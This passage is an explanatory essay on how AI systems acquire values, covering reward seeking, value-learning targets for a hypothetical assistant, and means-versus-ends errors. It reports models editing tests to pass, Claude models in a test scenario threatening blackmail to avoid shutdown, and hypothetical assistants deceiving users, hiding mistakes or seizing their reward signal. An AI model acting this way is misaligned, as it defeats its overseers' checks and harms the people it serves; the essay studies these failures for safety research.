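Researchers would have to make high scores useless to a model to tell whether it seeks them only as protection or for their own sake, perhaps by convincing it that its scores no longer affect how anyone trains or uses it. Only a model that sought high scores for their own sake should then keep seeking them. If that model had originally wanted them as protection, its desire for reward would be an instrumental leftover, like a miser's desire for money.

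### What reward hacking shows

Models often cheat. A model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the program or edit the tests. Engineers call this reward hacking, and many people take it as evidence that models aim at reward, contrary to what Turner argued in 2022.

Turner replies that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A system might try to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Or it might find an unintended way to produce work that gets a high reward, as a model does when it writes the answers into its program. Turner thinks nearly all cheating observed so far is of the second kind. A model that had learned to make tests pass by any available method would cheat the same way even if it did not seek reward.

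As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead the company's model, Claude, step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models do sometimes write that they are doing something to get a higher reward, but Turner points out that they may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what people have written about AI, or seeking reward for the sake of something else.

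This is a good reply to arguments from cheating alone, but it works less well against the experiment with promises. A model that only wanted to make the tests pass would have broken its promise whatever it believed about the grader. The late copy usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader preferred honesty, so its beliefs about reward must have influenced its behaviour. But doing what a grader favours is different from tampering with the grader, and nobody offered the model a choice like the one between reward and pizza.

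Training that encourages cheating can also make a model more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both and compared them with the original versions, using a harmless choice between two ways of writing code. Reversing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than a particular way of cheating.

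Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a trained system could come to aim at reward. He had argued that a learner develops other values first because it has no concept of reward early in training. This fits people, who love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. But a language model has already learned about reward, and about machines that pursue it, from its pretraining text, so credit assignment can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task.

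### Values from stories and principles

Models also take much of what they value from text. In one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, an AI system learns from emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some of the models' later training had encouraged this behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Most of the safety training was ordinary conversations, and in an unfamiliar situation the models fell back on what they had learned from text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. In a related test, a Claude model behaved considerably worse when the assistant in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right,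 the models picked up this behaviour from stories, much as the children who watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves, and the threats were not left over from reward.

Other text can have the opposite effect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues used models to write documents about this constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well. None of the stories was aimed at the blackmail test. Training a model to predict this material, before training it briefly on ordinary conversations, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

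In another set of experiments, the researchers trained a model on conversations they had selected or rewritten, and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

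In the most efficient examples, which were less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of situations like those in the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think it had learned both the right answers and ethical reasoning, though they admit they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

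In these experiments, training models to predict text changed how they behaved, even though they received no reward for behaving well. If such changes count as learned values, then language models do not learn all their values by reinforcement, and the equivalent of premise 1 is false for them.

A defender of the premise could count accurate prediction as a kind of reward, but that reward can't explain why one model came to favour honesty and another blackmail. A model scores as well for predicting a story about a blackmailer as for predicting one about an honest assistant. The two models' values differ because they had to predict different stories. The boy who got his respect for promises from his grandfather is a similar case.

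People also learn from stories and principles, but they feel hunger, pain and the comfort of being held before they can follow a story. A language model learns from stories first, and any rewards come later. It can therefore acquire values that were leftovers in people. Suppose a model learns to praise thrift from the memoirs of people who once saved in order to eat and ended up loving to save. Their thrift was a leftover, but the model has never been hungry or saved anything, so its own regard for thrift did not begin as a means to food or to anything else the memoirs describe.

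We know less about how well such values would survive later rewards. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning and found that those trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. But this stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. It therefore didn't test whether the values would survive rewards for acting against them, and the honesty of most adults hasn't been tested in that way either.

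A harder test would reward the model for breaking promises after documents had taught it to keep them. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. The o3 copies do not settle the matter either, because they had no safety training. If a model kept its promises over a long period when breaking them earned more reward, we could reasonably say that it valued keeping them for its own sake. That value would still not be a leftover from reward, because the model would have learned it from the documents.

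## What a system that learns human values should aim at

A personal assistant has to find out what one particular person values. Its designers therefore can't choose which values to describe to it, as Anthropic can in the documents it trains a model on. Nick Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to carry out whatever values he has written down and sealed in an envelope. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that such a system would have little reason to harm people while it was still guessing, since it would think harm probably went against what was written. Most people's values haven't been written down for a system to follow, so the designers need a value-learning target, the thing about a person that the system should estimate.

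Ruth, a hypothetical 40-year-old, cares a great deal about Dan, a school friend who now lives in New Zealand. She takes three sugars in her tea and saves a third of her salary. She started saving at 22, after an argument with her father about a loan, so that she would never have to ask him for money again. She now has far more than she needs for that. Some of the money is for her old age, but she also likes having it and would be sorry to stop saving.

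### Four targets for one person

The table shows what would happen to Ruth's three values under four possible targets.

| Target | Saving money | Love of Dan | Taste for sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her innate reward function | Lost, unless money itself triggers reward | Reduced to pleasant thoughts about him | Kept |
| Everything she now values | Kept whole | Kept | Kept |
| Her ends, without present means | Kept in part | Kept | Kept |
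| The values her rewards are evidence for | Kept if it still satisfies her | Kept if her rewards point to him | Kept |

An assistant that aimed at Ruth's innate reward function would estimate how her innate circuits turn events and thoughts into reward signals, and try to get her as much reward as possible. If Byrnes is right about compassion, the thought that Dan is well triggers some of that reward. Forging cheerful letters from Dan would produce the same thought, and would take less effort than helping him when he is ill. Giving Ruth a drug might take even less. The assistant could describe Ruth's reward circuitry perfectly and still do things to her that she would fight to prevent.

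Aiming at everything Ruth now values avoids this, but it makes the assistant bad at giving advice. Suppose a pension scheme would give her a more comfortable old age for half of what she now saves. An assistant that treated every pound in her account as good in itself, and also counted the old age it will pay for, would count part of the benefit twice and might advise her against the scheme. It would also preserve her mistakes, such as a craving for a chocolate bar that she would find disgusting if she tried it again.

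If the assistant aimed only at Ruth's ends, it would recommend the pension scheme and leave enough in her bank account for her to enjoy having savings. She would lose nothing she cares about, provided its estimate was right about how much of her saving is for old age and how much is for its own sake, which Ruth herself may not know.

The remaining target comes from Wentworth and Lorell's proposal that rewards are evidence of what a person values. The assistant might notice that Ruth has felt nothing for years when she looks at her balance, and conclude that she no longer cares about it, even if she says otherwise. That could be a useful discovery. But the same method could discard a value that reward never supported, like the respect for promises that a boy picked up from his grandfather. The assistant would also still have to decide which of Ruth's rewards to trust.

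### Why origin can't be the filter

Judging values by their history would not help the assistant avoid these difficulties if every learned value is a leftover. A rule that deleted whatever Ruth first valued because it led to something else would delete both her saving and her love of Dan. Only reward and the things that trigger it directly, such as sugar, would remain, so the assistant would be back to serving her innate reward function. If its designers also counted innate likings as leftovers from evolution, nothing would remain.

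Petersen discusses an argument that would make the problem worse. On this argument, a learner can learn a goal only by correcting it against some standard, which makes the goal a means to meeting that standard, so nobody can learn an end. Bostrom similarly thinks that a reinforcement learner only improves its estimates of what is instrumentally valuable, while its fixed reward function remains its final value. If this were true of people, Ruth's love of Dan would still be a means today. But the argument depends on the assumption that whatever corrects a learner's goals is itself one of those goals, and reward can shape what Ruth wants without her wanting reward.

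Petersen thinks people can learn an end by making a vague one more specific. His example is Scrooge, who hoards money until three ghosts visit him and then starts spreading good cheer. Scrooge's end may have changed, or he may have always wanted to be happy and the ghosts corrected his belief about how. Petersen counts both as learning, but an assistant that worked for Scrooge before the ghosts came would have to decide which was true. If hoarding was his end, the assistant should have helped him hoard, and if he was wrong about what would make him happy, it should have told him to go to his nephew's for Christmas.

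A defender of filtering by origin can reply that some leftovers are mistakes, and that an assistant that protected them would help nobody. The woman who reaches for her switched-off phone in the cinema would be glad to lose the habit. A man who went hungry as a child may still hide biscuits around the house and wish he didn't.

That is true, but the reason to drop them is that these people disown them. People also disown some innate likings and stand by many leftovers. Someone with diabetes, for example, may wish to lose their sweet tooth. The reply therefore supports a different filter, such as keeping whatever a person would endorse on reflection. A value's origin can still matter to that reflection. If Ruth realises that she saves because of an argument with a man who died ten years ago, she may decide to spend more or that she likes saving anyway.

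### Stuck at the airport

A system that aims at means as well as ends can do more damage than the pension example suggests. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a small model to show that even slightly mistaking a means for an end can make an assistant perform as badly as possible.

Their model has three situations, which a trip to see Dan can illustrate. Ruth is usually at home, where the reward is 0 a day. On 1 day in 100 she finds a flight she can afford, and then has to spend a day at the airport, which she dislikes, for a reward of −1. The next day she sees Dan, for a reward of 100, and then returns home. The numbers are invented, and the model ignores the length of the flight. A full round takes 102 days on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a day, which is the best she can do. The worst she can do is −1 a day, by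 going to the airport and staying there.

The value of being at the airport is nevertheless high, because Dan comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

β is the degree of mixing, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. Shifting or rescaling the learned reward makes no difference. Value means the reward still to come, relative to the long-run average. Only differences in value matter, so the table sets the value of being at home to 0. The last column uses a β of 0.05.

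| Situation | Ruth's reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the airport | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| With Dan | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The learned reward looks nearly right, with Dan far above everything else and the airport only slightly too high. But an assistant that maximises it will keep Ruth at the airport for good, because that yields 3.9 a day, compared with about 1.02 a day for the full round. With these numbers, this happens for any β above about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the result is the worst possible if the final reward is large enough and the chance of setting out is small enough.

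The trouble arises because Ruth can't see Dan often, and because she can stay at the airport, which is unpleasant but promising, for as long as the assistant likes. Sugar doesn't cause this trouble, since she can have another cup of tea whenever she wants. Saving may well cause it, because the things people save for are often rare, and going without is unpleasant but can continue indefinitely. An assistant that rated a growing balance slightly too highly could make Ruth live like a miser even if she had never cared about money for itself.

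A common way of learning what people want can easily cause such mixing. The system shows someone two short clips of behaviour, asks which is better, and assumes that the answer depends only on the reward within each clip. But people also think about what will happen next. If Ruth prefers a day that ends at the airport to one that ends at home, the system concludes that she likes airports. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons together link all the situations. The assistant would then rate the airport 97 points above home, and would leave Ruth there even if a day with Dan were worth only slightly more than 1. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

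Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about slight mixing covers only this model, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. They expect the problem to be more general, and imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists start by asking a patient to delay washing for perhaps a minute, then for longer periods. A system that had learned to treat these short delays as successes might keep asking for them for years, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more successes. Its makers would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then start treating some other early step as a success.

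### The top of the ladder

Marklund and colleagues also cite a 2018 agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, which it needed to finish the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function kept giving it reward for standing near its goal, while finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

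The agent comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert player's demonstrations and from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long.

The ladder is a weaker example of mistaking means for ends than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures of this kind only when they froze a learned reward function and trained a new agent on it. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, clips of the agent's new tricks soon received low ratings. Second, the comparisons behind the frozen reward functions seem to have come from a program that preferred whichever clip scored more points. Such a program doesn't look ahead, so human foresight can't have attached reward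 to the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues blame poor timing. A comparison shows which clip contained more reward but not exactly when it arrived, so the learned reward function can attach some of the reward to the moments before.

Their experiments with human judges fit the theory better. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit when play restarted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked the agent down for dying, which loses no points in the game, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and staying alive are useful ways to score, but the judges' feedback turned them into goals that competed with scoring. The network that collected useless keys failed for a different reason, since its reward function was correct but the network learned the wrong thing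 from it.

### When the assistant deletes an end

Designers who worried about the problem in the airport example might build an assistant that tends to treat anything useful as only a means. It could then make the opposite mistake and disregard something a person values for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the example of someone who tends to prefer chess clips in which the opponent loses a queen. If this person's only goal is to win, the system should learn to value winning and not captures. But some players would rather capture a queen brilliantly and lose than win a dull game, and a system that treated this preference as a means to winning would teach them to give it up.

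Almost everything Ruth loves is also useful to her. Dan cheers her up and once found her a job. An assistant could explain all her letters to him as a way of staying cheerful, and offer her a chatbot that cheers her up better. It might even favour this explanation because a chatbot is easier to supply than a flight to New Zealand. Petersen calls this kind of error "thinkful wishing". He warns that a system free to revise its view of its own goals will tend to drift towards goals that are easy to meet, as people do when they decide they never wanted what they can't have.

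People can make the same choices whether they value something as a means or as an end. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Suppose the first Alice gets 3 units of enjoyment from vegetables and 2 from ice cream, and ignores her health. The second gets 0 from vegetables and 2 from ice cream, but expects 3 units of future benefit from eating vegetables. Both value vegetables 1 unit more overall. Under the formula that Brown and Young used for their networks, both choose vegetables with probability 0.73, so the assistant could not tell them apart however often it saw this choice.

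One extra choice would distinguish the two Alices. If the assistant offers ice cream that is just as healthy as the vegetables, the first Alice still picks vegetables with probability 0.73. The second now rates the ice cream 2 points above the vegetables and picks vegetables with probability 0.12. To explain why this works, Marklund and Van Roy score each path by the reward along it plus the value of the situation where it ends. If two paths end in the same situation, the value at the end cancels out, and the choice depends only on what the person cares about along the way.

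The assistant could do the same for Ruth's saving by asking her to compare two years that end with the same savings and the same prospects. In the first, the money is in her account from January, but she can't touch it. In the second, it arrives on 31 December, and she has a few more meals out during the year. Somebody else covers any emergencies in both years. If Ruth wants money only for what it will buy later, she should choose the second year. If she prefers the first, she probably likes having the money.

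Marklund and Van Roy also tested whether a system could learn goals from choices between paths that don't always end in the same place. They simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so valued the other corners too, which led the two to make different choices. By estimating reward and value separately, the system recovered the same goal from both people's choices. But it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each person to get the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system learned faster from comparisons between paths with the same ending, especially when expectations about the future weighed heavily in people's choices.

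Ruth won't answer 15,000 questions, and her life is more complicated than a simulated world of 25 squares. The simulated people also chose according to the formula the system assumed, which real people may not do. If Ruth did something purely out of habit, for example, this method might record it as an end. It is also hard to construct the right comparison for friendship, since a year without Dan would never leave her in the same situation as a year with him.

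News is more informative in Dan's case. As in the persistence test, the assistant could look at what Ruth does when she learns that his happiness will soon bring her no pleasure, or that she can get all the cheering up she needs elsewhere. For her saving, the assistant could tell her that the state will pay for her old age in full, and see how much she still puts away. Both tests depend on Ruth believing what she hears, so an assistant that invented the news to test her would soon lose its best source of information.

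Until it has such evidence, the assistant has to act on a guess. Petersen describes a design, favoured by Bostrom, that gives each possible set of values a probability and acts on the weighted average. This design can still reproduce the airport problem. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that Ruth's rewards are as she says, and allows a 5 per cent chance that the value column shows how much she likes each situation. The weighted average then equals the learned reward in the table, and the assistant keeps her at the airport. She would complain on the first day, which could save her if the assistant were still learning, because it would then revise its 5 per cent. An assistant that had stopped learning would leave her there, much as the frozen reward function left the agent on its ladder.

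### Too much correction and too little

Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that it is also dangerous for an assistant to keep learning indefinitely if it learns its own desires from reward. He has in mind a future system that learns as he thinks brains do, with one process that teaches it about the world and another that keeps adjusting its desires to fit its reward function. Engineers could in principle stop the second process and leave the first running, because someone can learn a fact, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, without changing what they want.

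Suppose Ruth's assistant gets a reward whenever she says she is pleased. At first it learns to do things that please her. With more experience, it learns that hiding a mistake works as well as fixing it, and that pressing her to say she is pleased works even better. Each adjustment fits its desires more closely to the reward function but moves them further from what the designers meant by it. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and his extreme example is an AI that gets good feedback from people by kidnapping their families.

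If the engineers stop the adjustments early, the assistant's desires will depend on accidents, such as which tasks it met first. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens when the assistant's concepts change. Suppose the assistant learned to want Ruth's friendships to flourish before anyone could build a convincing simulation of Dan. Once the simulation exists, the assistant has to decide whether an evening with it counts. Ruth would imagine the evening and see how she felt about it, because her innate circuits still react to new thoughts. The assistant would have only its old associations with the word "friendship". Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because a word like "flourishing" partly means "good" to them. In a strange new case, they consult their own sense of what is good without noticing, so the concept seems to extend by itself.

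*The technical alignment problem*, which Byrnes first published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026, contains an earlier version of the dilemma. A system that perfectly predicts how much reward each plan will bring will rate seizing control of its reward signal as the best plan. If its predictions are imperfect, its desires don't match its reward function, which is a different kind of failure.

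Stopping at the right moment may not solve this, because a system can learn the bad desire first. Designers might punish an assistant for misleading Ruth, but they can do so only when someone notices. A desire to avoid getting caught fits these punishments as well as a desire to be honest does. Byrnes expects a system to learn the desire to avoid getting caught earlier, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch a lie. One commenter added that a system can have both problems at once.

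Another commenter doubted that the problem of new concepts is so severe, since language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine in this respect, but he thinks this is because they imitate people, and he expects reinforcement to matter more in later systems. If imitation remains central instead, his dilemma is less of a concern.

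Petersen hopes to make reward functions harder to exploit by combining many simple signals. A system rewarded only for smiles might fill the world with pictures of smiling faces. If its reward also required laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness and certain brain scans, in the right proportions, it might have to learn what usually causes them all. He admits that nobody knows the right combination, and that we may get only one attempt with a very powerful system. Byrnes would add that a powerful enough system could produce all of these signals by forcing or altering people.

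Byrnes offers no full solution, but he thinks the useful interventions will block some adjustments and allow others. In his account of compassion, for example, learning pauses when nobody is present. A designer might similarly let the assistant learn from Ruth's reactions only when she has seen everything it did.

The dilemma also gives a reason to want instrumental leftovers. A learner whose desires always matched its reward function would have none, and it would deceive Ruth as soon as deception earned more reward. The designers of her assistant want it to keep caring about her even then, so they want it to have a desire that reward produced but that no longer depends on reward.

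### Records of where preferences came from

Byrnes tentatively suggests linking each of an artificial system's preferences to the drive behind it. These links could help people who inspect the system, but they would probably not affect what it does.

Suppose Ruth's assistant has come to like writing cheerful summaries of her finances. An engineer looks up the record of where this preference came from and finds that it grew out of her approval. The engineer can then check whether she approved because the news was good or because the summary left out the bad news, a question the engineer might not have thought to ask without the record. A preference for telling her promptly about bank charges might also have come from her approval and be worth keeping, so the engineer can't use the record to delete every preference that came from approval.

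The record would also have gaps. If the assistant learned to value honesty by predicting documents, as some Claude models appear to have done, there would be no reward to link that value to. And a preference that started as a means may since have become an end, or the reverse, though its origin has not changed.

A record like this would cover only the assistant's preferences, and nobody has one for Ruth. She remembers the argument with her father, but she may be wrong about how much it affected her saving, and twenty years of payslips wouldn't show whether she is. The assistant would learn more by asking her which of the two years she would choose.
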